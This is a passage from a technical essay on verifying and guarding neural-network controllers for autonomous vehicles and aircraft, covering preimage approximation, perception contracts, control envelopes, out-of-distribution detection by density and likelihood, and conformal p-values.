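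*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) and its successor *PREMAP* (2024) apply this idea to inputs from a box, where each number has its own range. They compute a union of polytopes, as large as possible for an inner approximation and as small as possible for an outer one. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) reports that rival methods that split input ranges work poorly with more than a few inputs. Splitting on neurons works better, but PREMAP could still only handle fully connected networks of moderate size, and image networks are usually convolutional, with many more neurons.

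PREMAP2, Björklund and colleagues' improved version of PREMAP, handles some convolutional networks and is at least ten times as fast on reinforcement-learning control tasks. On images, they tested it against patches, such as a sticker or a sunbeam covering part of a traffic sign. Every pixel outside a small square is fixed, and the pixels inside it may take any colour. The resulting precondition therefore applies only to versions of one photograph that differ inside the square, not to all the images a vehicle's camera might take.

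When even approximate proofs take too long, sampling is an alternative. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) adapts random forests, which combine many decision trees, to find regions of almost entirely good inputs. The method gives a statistical guarantee that, with high confidence, only a small share of each region is bad.

Another option is to build the network so that its preimages are simple from the start. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, use the form

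F(x) = min over r of [β_r + φ_r(d_r(x))]

where d_r(x) is a weighted distance from x to a learned centre c_r, β_r is a constant, and φ_r is any function that starts at 0 and keeps increasing without limit, possibly itself a neural network. F(x) is at most g exactly when at least one term is at most g, that is, when x lies within a certain distance of at least one centre. So the preimage of "at most g" is a union of ellipsoids, one per term at most. Between 0 and 2, the two-neuron network can be written in this form as the smaller of |x| and |x − 2|. Setting g = 0.5 gives all points within 0.5 of either 0 or 2, which are the same two pieces as before.

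Hess and Feuerriegel prove that such networks can approximate any continuous function, but they stress that the preimage is exact only for the learned network, not for the real quantity it predicts. Matrix size is also a problem for images. For a small camera image of 57,600 numbers, the full weight matrix of a single ellipsoid would have more than three billion entries.

A runtime guard can decide exactly whether x is in the preimage by running the network on x and checking the output, so it does not need any of these sets. This amounts to checking the action instead of the input. The explicit set is useful to people who need to know which inputs are in the preimage before the vehicle drives, such as a reviewer or the author of the calling code.

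Choosing the postcondition is the greater difficulty. All these methods start from a condition on the network's output, such as a steering angle between −5° and 5°. But whether an angle is acceptable depends on the road; steering 10° to the left is correct only in some bends. Even an exact preimage of a range of angles is therefore not the set of inputs for which the network steers acceptably.

### DeepInfer

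In *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) present DeepInfer, a tool meant to derive a precondition for correct predictions from a network's weights. It starts from the postcondition that the network's output is at least 0.95 and works back to the input, using one rule for each kind of neuron. They tested it on 29 small classifiers trained on four datasets covering diabetes patients, house prices, bank customers and German loan applicants. On the more accurate classifiers, DeepInfer had a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84. SelfChecker, an earlier tool that compares a network's internal activity with its activity on the training data, had a recall of 0.59 and an F1 score of 0.52.

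DeepInfer's calculation does not yield a weakest precondition, although Ahmed and colleagues present it as weakest-precondition reasoning. A layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. W usually has no inverse, because layers differ in size, so DeepInfer uses the least-squares inverse (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ, which finds the closest fit. It then turns the result into a separate bound on each input number.

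An inequality cannot be carried back through a layer by finding the smallest input that meets it exactly and reading each coordinate as a bound. Take a layer with the single output y = x₁ − x₂ and the postcondition y ≥ 1. The weakest precondition is x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1. The smallest input that gives y = 1 is x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = −0.5, which would give the bounds x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ −0.5. The input (0.5, 3) meets both bounds but gives y = −2.5, so the bounds are not an inner approximation of the weakest precondition. They are not an outer approximation either, because the input (2, −1) violates the second bound but gives y = 3.

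DeepInfer doesn't apply its bounds strictly either. It counts how often the validation data (examples kept out of training) violate the bound on each feature, and uses the average count as a threshold. For new data, it compares each feature's violation count with that threshold, and reports that the prediction is probably wrong if more features are above the threshold than below it. A single violation would be enough to fail a true precondition, so DeepInfer should be judged as a statistical detector whose score comes from the network's weights.

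DeepInfer's published recall and F1 scores don't directly measure the share of errors it caught. Ahmed and colleagues treat correct predictions as the positive class, so a recall of 0.98 means that DeepInfer accepted 98% of the correct predictions. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of accepted predictions that were correct. A guard that accepted every prediction, and so caught no errors, would have a recall of 1. For a classifier that is right 77% of the time, like the diabetes classifier in their introductory example, that guard's F1 would be 0.87.

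Results for individual classifiers are more informative than the averages. One of the German loan classifiers made 2 wrong predictions out of 200. DeepInfer accepted both of them, along with 193 of the 198 correct ones, which gives an F1 of 0.98. For another classifier with 2 errors in 200, it caught one error and rejected 56 correct predictions. Two errors per classifier are too few to show how well the method works, but the high averages are not evidence that it catches errors. The postcondition could not have guaranteed that it would, because an output above 0.95 means only that the network is confident, and the weights alone contain no information about whether a particular patient has diabetes.

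### What the steering rule needs from the network

The alternative is to derive the precondition from the task. Suppose the makers of the imaginary vehicle replace their policy with a perception network that estimates the cross-track error and heading error from the image, and a short hand-written steering rule that uses those estimates. Engineers can analyse the rule and the vehicle's motion with established methods, and ask how wrong the estimates can be before the vehicle leaves its lane.

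Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, worked this out for TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must not turn more than 35° away from it. Write M for the controller and the aircraft's motion together, and P for this requirement. The *weakest assumption* A is the condition such that, for every possible perception component N,

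M together with N satisfies P if and only if N satisfies A.

The weakest assumption is the counterpart of the weakest precondition for a system that runs in a loop. The algorithm that computes it uses a model that divides the taxiway into three strips (left, middle and right) and the heading into three ranges, and gives the controller three commands (go straight, turn left and turn right). The algorithm assumes the network can report anything and marks every state in which the aircraft breaks the requirement. It then works backwards, marking each state from which the aircraft will reach a marked one whatever the network reports. The weakest assumption is that the network never makes a report that leads to a marked state.

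A network can misjudge the aircraft's position by several metres and still meet the assumption, which ordinary accuracy scores would not reveal. If the aircraft is in the right-hand strip and pointing further right, three of the network's nine possible reports are safe because they make the controller turn left. These are the true report ("right-hand strip, pointing right"), "right-hand strip, pointing straight", and "middle strip, pointing right". Any of the other six leads to a violation.

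Checking that condition requires the aircraft's true position, but the aircraft uses TaxiNet because that position is unavailable. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed another assumption that depends only on the network's reports. This works in their model because the aircraft starts at a known place and each command has a definite effect, so the sequence of reports determines its position. It would be less reliable on a real taxiway, where wind and tyre slip also move the aircraft. The resulting guard is small, with 7 internal states for the 9 possible reports and 301 when they divided the taxiway into 101 strips. An assumption about reports alone is never more permissive than one that also uses the true position, and it can be so strict that no network meets it.

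The guard makes the system safer but also interrupts it. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images to estimate how often it makes each kind of error, then calculated the probability that the guard would abort a run. For both versions of the network they tried, that probability approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version.

The weakest assumption can therefore serve as the steering rule's precondition. The analysis does not use the network's internals. It specifies what the network must achieve, but does not identify the images on which the network will achieve it.

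### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* adds data about how the network actually behaves. In the definition by Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, it is a function M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates. It must meet two conditions over a stated range of environments:

- conformance: in every such environment, the network's estimate in state x lies in M(x)
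- correctness: if the controller receives any estimates from these sets, the system still meets its safety requirement

For the vehicle, the contract might require the estimate to lie between 30 and 70 cm to the left of the centre line whenever the vehicle is 50 cm to the left. Allowing a larger set of estimates makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder, and the two may be incompatible if the range of environments is too wide.

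Li and colleagues build the sets from simulated data. They sample states and environments, record the network's estimates, and fit one function for the centre of M(x) and another for its radius, so that a chosen share of the samples falls inside. To know the true share to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, they need

n = −ln δ / (2ε²)

samples. For ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, this is about 34,500. They then compute all the states that the system could reach with estimates from M. If some of these are unsafe, the algorithm divides the starting states into smaller groups, removes environments in which the network performs badly, and fits the contract again.

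They applied this to a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway from 2.3 km away and estimates its position from a camera image. The environment had two variables, the brightness of the surroundings and the angle of a lamp that stood in for the sun. After 12 rounds, the algorithm arrived at an irregularly shaped set of environments. The set excluded very dim and very bright surroundings. It also excluded a patch of nearly normal brightness with the lamp between about 14° and 23°, because glare washed out the runway markings that the network relies on. At the same angles in much dimmer surroundings, the lamp made up for the missing light and the network worked well. As with the two-neuron network, no single range of brightness or angle describes the set.

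All 30 test landings inside the set met the requirement, and 8 of 10 outside it failed. The proof assumes that every estimate lies in M(x), but only 92.4% of the samples did, so the proof does not fully cover even the landings inside the set. Li and colleagues also point out that the 92.4% figure holds only if conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples.

Even so, an operator can use the set of environments, which is a condition on daylight and the position of the sun. It resembles a declared domain but is based on tests of the actual network. A planner could compute the sun's angle from a trip's time and route, and avoid the glare that misleads the imaginary vehicle.

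The contract M itself is harder to use on the road, since it takes the true state as its input. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, turn it around. Given an estimate y, they consider

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y ∈ M(x) },

the set of all states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the vehicle were in the riskiest of these states, for example the one closest to the car in front. If the true state is always in the set, and if an action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one, the vehicle provably stays safe.

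Miao and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with two widely used networks, one that detects cars and one that detects lane markings. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios, all of which were safe when the controller received the true state. With the networks' estimates, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of these safe and lengthened trips by 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state was at some point outside the set, which they had learned from about 5,000 examples. The 9 scenarios that were safe without the correction were exactly those with clear skies. A precondition requiring clear skies would therefore have separated the safe scenarios from the unsafe ones in this experiment, though the other five kinds of weather were deliberately extreme.

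The same inversion has worked on a physical drone. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a network to turn the drone's state and its estimate of a landing pad's position into an ellipsoid that very probably contains the pad. The true position was outside the ellipsoid in fewer than 0.2% of test cases. A controller that used the ellipsoids landed the drone safely on the pad, while one that treated the estimates as exact failed.

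### Control envelopes and regions of attraction

Much stronger results are possible when a controller receives a few measured quantities instead of an image. A *control envelope* lists all the actions allowed in each state and comes with a proof that any controller taking only those actions is safe forever. The proof relies on an *invariant*, a set of states that the system never leaves as long as it takes only allowed actions.

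Teuber and colleagues illustrate this with a car that follows another one travelling at constant speed. Slightly simplified, the invariant is that the gap exceeds v²/(2B), where v is the closing speed and B is the maximum braking deceleration. At v = 10 m/s and B = 5 m/s², that is 10 metres. Full braking is always allowed, and any other action is allowed if the invariant will still hold at the car's next decision. To verify a learned controller, they prove that the network chooses an allowed action in every state that satisfies the invariant. Since allowed actions preserve the invariant, each step establishes the precondition for the next, and the guarantee has no time limit.

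The invariant is a full precondition in the design-by-contract sense, and it covers every state in a large region instead of only those near a few examples. Teuber and colleagues examined eight networks for aircraft collision avoidance, one for each previous instruction to the pilot. For cases where the other aircraft flies level, they proved two networks safe and listed all the unsafe regions of the other six. In one of those regions, the network reverses an earlier instruction to climb, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. At 270 neurons, these were the largest networks they had verified. Even the small camera network of Couto and colleagues has far larger inputs than these, and no one has an envelope defined in pixels.

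A *region of attraction* is a set of states from which a controlled system returns to its target, such as the centre of the lane. Suppose that the vehicle's sideways distance from the centre, p metres, changes at each step to

0.5p + 0.125p³.

The new distance is smaller than the old one if 0.5 + 0.125p² < 1, which holds when the vehicle is less than 2 metres from the centre on either side. From 1 metre away, the vehicle moves to about 0.63 metres and then closer still, but from 3 metres away it moves to almost 4.9 metres. The region of attraction is therefore everything within 2 metres of the centre.

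To certify such a region for a more complicated system, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which is a function V of the state that is zero at the target, is positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step. For the simple system here, V = p² works. If V decreases wherever it is below some value c, the states with V < c form a certified region of attraction. A related kind of function, called a barrier certificate, proves that a system never enters unsafe states.

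For complicated systems, V may itself be a neural network, and then someone has to prove that it has the required properties everywhere. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* explains that this is again a preimage problem, since it requires finding all the states for which a network's output falls in a forbidden range. The paper's method lists such states approximately during training, so that training can correct V where it fails. The limits on network size are therefore much the same as for other preimage problems. According to Teuber and colleagues, earlier proofs over an unbounded time horizon had not gone beyond about 30 neurons in comparable settings.

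### What each guard must observe

These preconditions are about different things, and a guard can only test what it has access to.

| Method | What the guard must observe | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Preimage approximation | raw input | proof about the output, not about the road |
| DeepInfer | raw input, as a table of numbers | statistical evidence |
| Weakest assumption, full version | true state and network's output | proof, given the model of motion |
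| Weakest assumption, reports only | network's output over time | proof, given the model of motion and a known start |
| Perception contract | true state and network's output; environment | proof, if every estimate conforms |
| Inverted perception contract | network's output, sometimes the vehicle's own state | proof, if the true state is in the set |
| Control envelope | true state | proof without time limit |
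| Certified region of attraction | true state | proof of return to the target |

The strongest guarantees mostly rely on preconditions about the true state, which a vehicle with only a camera has to infer from images. This is sometimes impossible, because two states can produce the same image when only one of them meets the precondition. Any guard that uses only the image will then be wrong about one of them. It can avoid missing violations by raising an alarm whenever any state consistent with the image violates the precondition, but in poor visibility this may trigger alarms almost constantly.

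Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, met this problem with a simulated small racing car that measures distances to the walls with a laser scanner. They divided the track into five kinds of segment, trained a controller for each, and found ranges of positions, speeds and headings to serve as preconditions and postconditions. When a corner is beyond the scanner's range, a sharp right turn produces the same readings as a straight, so the car cannot check which segment's precondition applies. They proved that the car gets through each segment even if it temporarily uses the wrong controller, and that each segment's postcondition implies the precondition of any segment that may follow. If the car starts in a state that satisfies the first precondition, all later ones hold without a test, as Meyer's rules allow.

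Without such a proof, the perception network's own estimate of the state is a poor basis for testing the precondition, because it is least reliable when the guard is most needed. In the measurements by Păsăreanu and colleagues, when the aircraft was in the left-hand strip of the taxiway, TaxiNet placed it in the middle 68% of the time. A guard that relied on this estimate would have missed these errors. A separate sensor, such as satellite positioning, would give the guard an independent estimate, but if that were always available and accurate to a few centimetres, the vehicle would have little need for a camera to find its lane.

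## Checking one input against a range and against a learned distribution

The makers can write the precondition 0 ≤ v ≤ 15 for the vehicle's speed v. An obvious counterpart for the image x is "x comes from P", where P is the training distribution. Both conditions could go in the same `require` clause, but only the speed condition is a property of the value the guard receives.

| Question | 0 ≤ v ≤ 15 | x comes from P |
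|---|---|---|
| Is it true or false of a single value? | yes | no, it depends on how the value arose |
| Who wrote it? | an engineer, as two numbers | nobody; it follows from where and when the training drives took place |
| Can the caller evaluate it? | yes, exactly | no, only a substitute for it |
| Can earlier code guarantee it? | yes, a speed governor can | no |
| What does a wrong verdict mean? | a bug, a bad sensor or a badly chosen limit | possibly no fault at all, since the best possible guard also errs |

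### What can go wrong with a range check

The comparison itself is simple, but it can mishandle "not a number" (NaN), a special value that floating-point arithmetic produces for operations such as 0/0. NaN < 0 and NaN > 15 are both false, so a guard that raises an alarm if v < 0 or v > 15 lets NaN through. A guard that accepts v only if 0 ≤ v and v ≤ 15 rejects it.

A range check can compare the input correctly and still fail because the limit is wrong. If the guard accepts speeds up to 15 m/s but the policy cuts corners in tight bends above 13 m/s, a vehicle entering such a bend at 14 m/s passes the check and leaves its lane. The check can also fail because the reading is wrong. If a wheel locks during braking, its speed sensor reports 0 while the vehicle slides at 10 m/s, and the guard accepts the reading because 0 is within the range. In both cases the engineers know what to look for,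 and they can find the bad limit with test drives and the bad reading with a second sensor.

### Where an input came from

Statisticians have long defined outliers by their origin. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) cites a widely accepted definition by Hawkins, in which an outlier deviates so much from other observations that one suspects a "different mechanism" produced it. Under this definition, the deviation is only evidence of a different origin. In the formal set-up of *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025), every test input has a hidden label that records which of two distributions generated it, so two identical images can have different labels. The detector has to predict the label.

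*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each input is a single number, x. Training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and out-of-distribution inputs follow one with mean 2. Both have standard deviation 1. At x = 1 the two densities are equal, so that value is no evidence either way. If both kinds of input are equally common, the best possible guard raises an alarm when x is above 1, and it misclassifies about 16% of each kind. A more sophisticated program can't reduce this error, because x contains no further information.

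The best verdict also depends on how common OOD inputs are. If they make up a share π of all inputs, and p and q are the training and OOD densities, then

P(OOD, given x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)).

When π is 1%, x has to reach about 3.3 before the input is more likely than not to be OOD. An input of 2 would therefore justify an alarm where half the inputs are OOD, but not where only 1% are. The result of the range check on speed doesn't depend on how often the vehicle speeds, so 14 m/s is always within the limit.

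For a vehicle, nobody knows π or q. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that if the two distributions may overlap in any way, no method that learns only from training samples is guaranteed to approach the best achievable error rate, however many samples it gets. They conclude that engineers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

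### Requiring a high density

Engineers can require that P have a high enough density p(x) at the input x, instead of asking where x came from. A density is probability per unit of length, area or volume. For a given P, it depends only on the value of x, so a condition such as "p(x) is at least 0.2" is either true or false for each input.

But the answer depends on how the software represents the input. Suppose that x is a single number between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x. The guard raises an alarm when the density is below 0.2, which means for x below 0.1, and this happens to 1% of training inputs. Another programmer stores y = x² instead. No information is lost, since taking the square root recovers x. The density in the new coordinate is the old density divided by the rate at which y changes with x:

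p(x) / |dy/dx| = 2x / 2x = 1

Every input now has the same density, so no density threshold can separate 0.05 from 0.95. If the programmer stores x³, the density becomes 2x / 3x² = 2/(3x), which is highest for the smallest inputs. A guard that flags the least dense 1% then flags numbers just below 1, which originally had the highest density.

Changes like this are routine in cameras, which commonly store roughly the square root of the light intensity. Squaring a pixel value therefore roughly recovers the intensity. Squaring a speed v does not affect the range check, because 0 ≤ v ≤ 15 and 0 ≤ v² ≤ 225 admit the same non-negative speeds.

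Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make this observation a general objection. They argue that a detector with unlimited data should classify an input the same way under any continuous, reversible change of representation, and they show that density thresholds fail this requirement. For almost any way of scoring inputs, some change of representation makes each input's density equal to its score. In two or more dimensions, a change of representation can even swap the densities of a normal input and an abnormal one without changing the overall distribution.

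They also constructed an example with ordinary pixel values, a picture in which nearly all the pixels are shades of black, with red, green and blue values between 0 and 10. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a dark grey just above the blacks. A viewer picks out the white specks, but a density threshold flags only the grey. The blacks are spread over a volume of colour values a thousand times as large as the whites, so black and white have the same density, and the grey has a tenth of it.

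Dividing by a second density removes the dependence on coordinates. If the alternative to P is a uniform distribution of x between 0 and 1, the ratio of the densities is 2x. In the coordinate y, the training density is 1 and the alternative's density is 1/(2x), so the ratio is again 2x. However, someone has to specify the alternative, and a ratio that compares dry roads with fog may be useless for detecting glare. Thresholding the plain density is equivalent to choosing an alternative that is uniform in whatever coordinates the software uses.

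This is also why a better model of P can be a worse detector. In the example with means 0 and 2, a perfect model of the training distribution gives low density to inputs far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the mean far to the left gives lower density to larger inputs, which is the best possible ranking here, and its AUROC is 0.92. Li, Lu and colleagues saw the same effect on real photographs. As they deliberately worsened a density model's fit to the features that a network computed from the images, the model got steadily better at detecting OOD images.

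### The densest input and the typical input

In many dimensions, the inputs with the highest density may never occur. Suppose an input consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The joint density is highest at the origin, where all the numbers are 0. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of the 1,000 squares, each of which is 1 on average, so the sum is close to 1,000 and the distance is close to 31.6. Nearly every sample lies between 29 and 34. The density at the origin is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at distance 31.6, but the region around the origin has so little volume that in practice no sample lands there.

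*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with images. If a Gaussian distribution over images is centred on a uniformly grey image, that image has the highest density, yet samples from the distribution never look like it. A guard that accepts any input with high density under such a model would therefore accept a plain grey frame, which is roughly what a camera produces in thick fog.

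Their remedy is to accept inputs whose density is ordinary instead of high. The average of −log p(x) over a distribution is its entropy H, and the guard accepts x if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some tolerance ε. For the Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the left side is half the difference between 1,000 and the squared distance from the origin. That is 500 at the origin and usually less than 50 for a sample, so the test rejects the origin as it should.

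The test also accepts inputs that it should reject. If the first number is √1000 and the other 999 are zero, the left side is 0 and the input passes, although samples practically never contain a number that large. More generally, Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect another distribution whose typical inputs all lie among the typical inputs of P. The test also still depends on the choice of coordinates. In the coordinate y = x² of the earlier example, the density is 1 everywhere, so every input is typical.

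### Likelihoods from generative models

For camera images, P is unknown, so engineers have to estimate its density. They can use a generative model, a network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. Some of these models also compute a density for any image, which researchers usually call its likelihood. A normalizing flow, for example, uses a reversible function to turn an image into noise, computes the density of the noise, and converts that into a density for the image with the same change-of-coordinates rule as before.

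In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed likelihoods for new CIFAR-10 photographs and for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.464 bits per dimension on average and the house numbers only 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the house numbers needed about 3,300 fewer bits per image, even though the model had not been trained on any of them.

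The same problem appeared with other models and datasets. Two other types of generative model also gave higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and one trained on celebrity faces gave higher likelihood to house numbers. But a Glow model trained on house numbers gave the CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, as it should.

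The most useful explanation concerns how varied the images are. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, point out that the preference appears particularly when the new images are simpler than the training images. For a perfect model of P, the average log-likelihood of training inputs minus that of inputs from another distribution Q is

KL(Q, P) + H(Q) − H(P).

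KL(Q, P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P and is never negative. H is the entropy, which is low for distributions with little variety. If Q has much less variety than P, the expression can be negative, and then the unfamiliar inputs have the higher likelihood even under a perfect model. Images of house numbers have this lower variety because their backgrounds are smooth.

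*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including typicality and the idea that likelihood mostly reflects low-level features, which are similar across datasets, and hardly reflects what a picture shows. Some researchers instead blame poor estimation of P. Le Lan and Dinh say that this conclusion follows if one assumes that P can never produce the unfamiliar images, an assumption they doubt.

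Newer models have not removed the problem. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared several corrections on the same flow model. The complexity method adjusts the likelihood for how simple the image is, and the ratio method divides it by the likelihood under a second model. A selection of the paper's rounded AUROC values shows how much the results depend on the pair of datasets.

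| Score | Trained on photographs, tested on house numbers | Trained on house numbers, tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on faces | Trained on digits, tested on clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Complexity | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Typicality (entropy) | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
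| Kim and Yoon's method | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Similarity alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.03 means the ranking is almost perfectly backwards. Reversing the score would fix that column but ruin the next one. The three standard corrections raise the 0.03 considerably, but each does worse than chance on some other pair. According to *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), such corrections are all limited because they rely on one or a few numbers derived from the overall likelihood.

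Kim and Yoon's own method does well everywhere, but the likelihood contributes little to its performance. A separate network, pretrained on a large image collection, measures how similar the input is to the training images. The method adds more random noise to less similar inputs and then computes the likelihood. It works about as well when the flow receives only the noise. The similarity alone gives equal or slightly better results on most of the pairs, and Kim and Yoon do not claim that their method beats it on those pairs.

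Many recent detectors use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. These detectors add noise to an image, use the model to remove it, and usually score the image by its reconstruction error, the distance between the result and the original. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows why a low error is weak evidence that an input resembles the training data. In a simplified version of its argument, the training inputs are the numbers −1 and +1, equally often. Under heavy noise the two are nearly indistinguishable, so the model's best estimate of the original is close to 0. The input 0 therefore has the smallest error, even though it never occurs in training.

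DUO adds a measure of how strongly the model's internal activity reacts to small changes in the image. Its average AUROC over 12 pairs of datasets is 0.897, compared with 0.838 for the best earlier method and 0.584 for plain diffusion likelihood. On one pair, with everyday photographs for training and faces as OOD images, DUO reaches only 0.544, barely better than chance. An older detector scores 0.887 on that pair, but 0.328 on a pair where DUO is almost perfect. DUO also takes 0.28 seconds per image on a data-centre processor. The imaginary vehicle needs a new steering command every 0.05 seconds, so it would issue five commands before DUO finished checking one image.

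These failures may not occur when the input is a few measured quantities. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats the inversion as rare in tabular data. A density score computed from the vehicle's speed, acceleration and steering angle could therefore be more reliable than one computed from its images.

### Inputs that the training distribution can produce

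The support of P is, roughly, the set of inputs that P can produce at all. Requiring x to be in the support has one advantage over requiring high density, which is that a reversible, continuous change of coordinates never changes whether x passes. However, the support is hard to find from samples.

Checking a speed against a learned support is a range check if the possible training speeds form an unbroken range. The smallest and largest recorded speeds are then good estimates of the ends of that range. The chance that one more independent speed falls outside the range of n earlier ones is 2/(n + 1), or 0.2% for 999 recordings.

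The counterpart in more dimensions is the convex hull, the smallest set that contains all the samples and every straight line between its points. For images, the hull includes too much. It contains the average of a picture of a left bend and a picture of a right bend, which shows two faint roads and could not have come from any training drive. The hull can also include too little. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a distribution that places almost all its probability on the edge of a disc and the rest inside. The hull touches the edge only at the sampled points, so it excludes nearly every new input, however many samples there are.

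More data does not solve the general problem. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection can be impossible to learn even if the training and out-of-distribution (OOD) distributions share no inputs. In their argument, the valid inputs are all the numbers from 0 to 1 except one, and the missing number is the OOD input. Any finite sample leaves infinitely many numbers that could be the missing one. A guard that accepts unseen numbers may accept the OOD input every time it occurs, while a guard that rejects them all rejects nearly every valid input. If half of all inputs are OOD, then for every method there are some such cases where it is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average.

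Fang and colleagues prove a more favourable theorem for fully connected networks. Detection is learnable if the supports do not overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet the second condition, but a small camera image of 57,600 numbers with 256 levels each has 256⁵⁷⁶⁰⁰ possible values, a count with more than 138,000 digits.

Detection becomes possible if engineers know in advance that every OOD input is farther than some distance r from everything P can produce. The guard then accepts an input only if it lies within r of a training sample, so it never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as samples are added. But engineers can't get r from the data, and for images no value is obviously right. Brightening the small image by 10 levels moves it a distance of 10 × √57600 = 2,400. If 100 pixels of lane marking fade by 100 levels in all three colours,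 the image moves only 100 × √300, or about 1,730. An r large enough to accept the harmless brightening therefore also accepts the faded marking.

Le Lan and Dinh observe that even slight Gaussian noise gives every image a density above zero. Every image is then in the support, so a check for membership in the support always passes, even for a picture of the ceiling. Excluding extremely improbable images again requires a density threshold, which depends on the choice of coordinates.

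### The condition that the code evaluates

All these guards compare a score with a threshold, and the vehicle's makers choose both. The score may be a likelihood, a distance to the nearest training image or a reconstruction error. To set the threshold, the makers might compute scores for 10,000 set-aside training images and take the value that 99% of them do not exceed, say 3.2. By design, about 1% of new images from the same distribution will then cause an alarm. The calculation uses no OOD images, so it doesn't estimate how many violations the guard will miss.

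The resulting condition, s(x) ≤ 3.2, is as definite as the speed limit, but it has no meaning outside the program. Engineers can defend a limit of 15 m/s by pointing to the bends and the steering, while 3.2 is only the score at some position in a sorted list. If the scoring method adds random noise, the program must fix the random numbers, or the same image may pass on one call and fail on the next.

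A name like `in_distribution(x)` would also misdescribe the condition. The function would return false for about one in a hundred familiar images, and with likelihood as its score it could return true for nearly every image of a house number. The name `score_at_most(x, 3.2)` would be accurate, and it would keep the check separate from the question of whether a low score is good evidence that the policy will steer well.

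## Testing a stream of inputs against the training data

A long run of images can reveal which distribution they came from, though a single image cannot. In the earlier example with means 0 and 2, the best guard misclassified about 16% of single inputs. If it instead averages four independent inputs from the same source and compares the average with 1, it misclassifies 2.3% of such groups. With nine inputs, the rate is 0.13%. The error rate falls because the standard deviation of an average of n independent inputs is that of a single input divided by √n.

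Testing several images together delays the result. At 20 images a second, nine images take 0.45 seconds, and at top speed the vehicle covers almost 7 metres in that time. Neighbouring images of a road also aren't independent, and nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar images will look like.

### The conformal p-value

Instead of the raw score, a guard can use the score's rank among the scores of familiar images. The *conformal p-value* is such a rank, and the guard computes it in four steps:

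1. The makers set aside n familiar images, the calibration set, which they do not use to build the score.
2. They compute the score of each one and store the n results.
3. On the road, the guard computes the score s(x) of the new image x.
4. It counts the stored scores that are at least as high as s(x), adds one for the new image itself, and divides by n + 1.

With 999 calibration images, four of which score at least as high as the new one, p = (4 + 1)/1000 = 0.005.

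A guard that raises an alarm whenever p ≤ α has a false-alarm rate of at most α, provided that all the images, old and new, are *exchangeable*. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) defines inputs as exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The bound holds because, if every order is equally likely, the new image is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it is among the top five with probability 5/1000.

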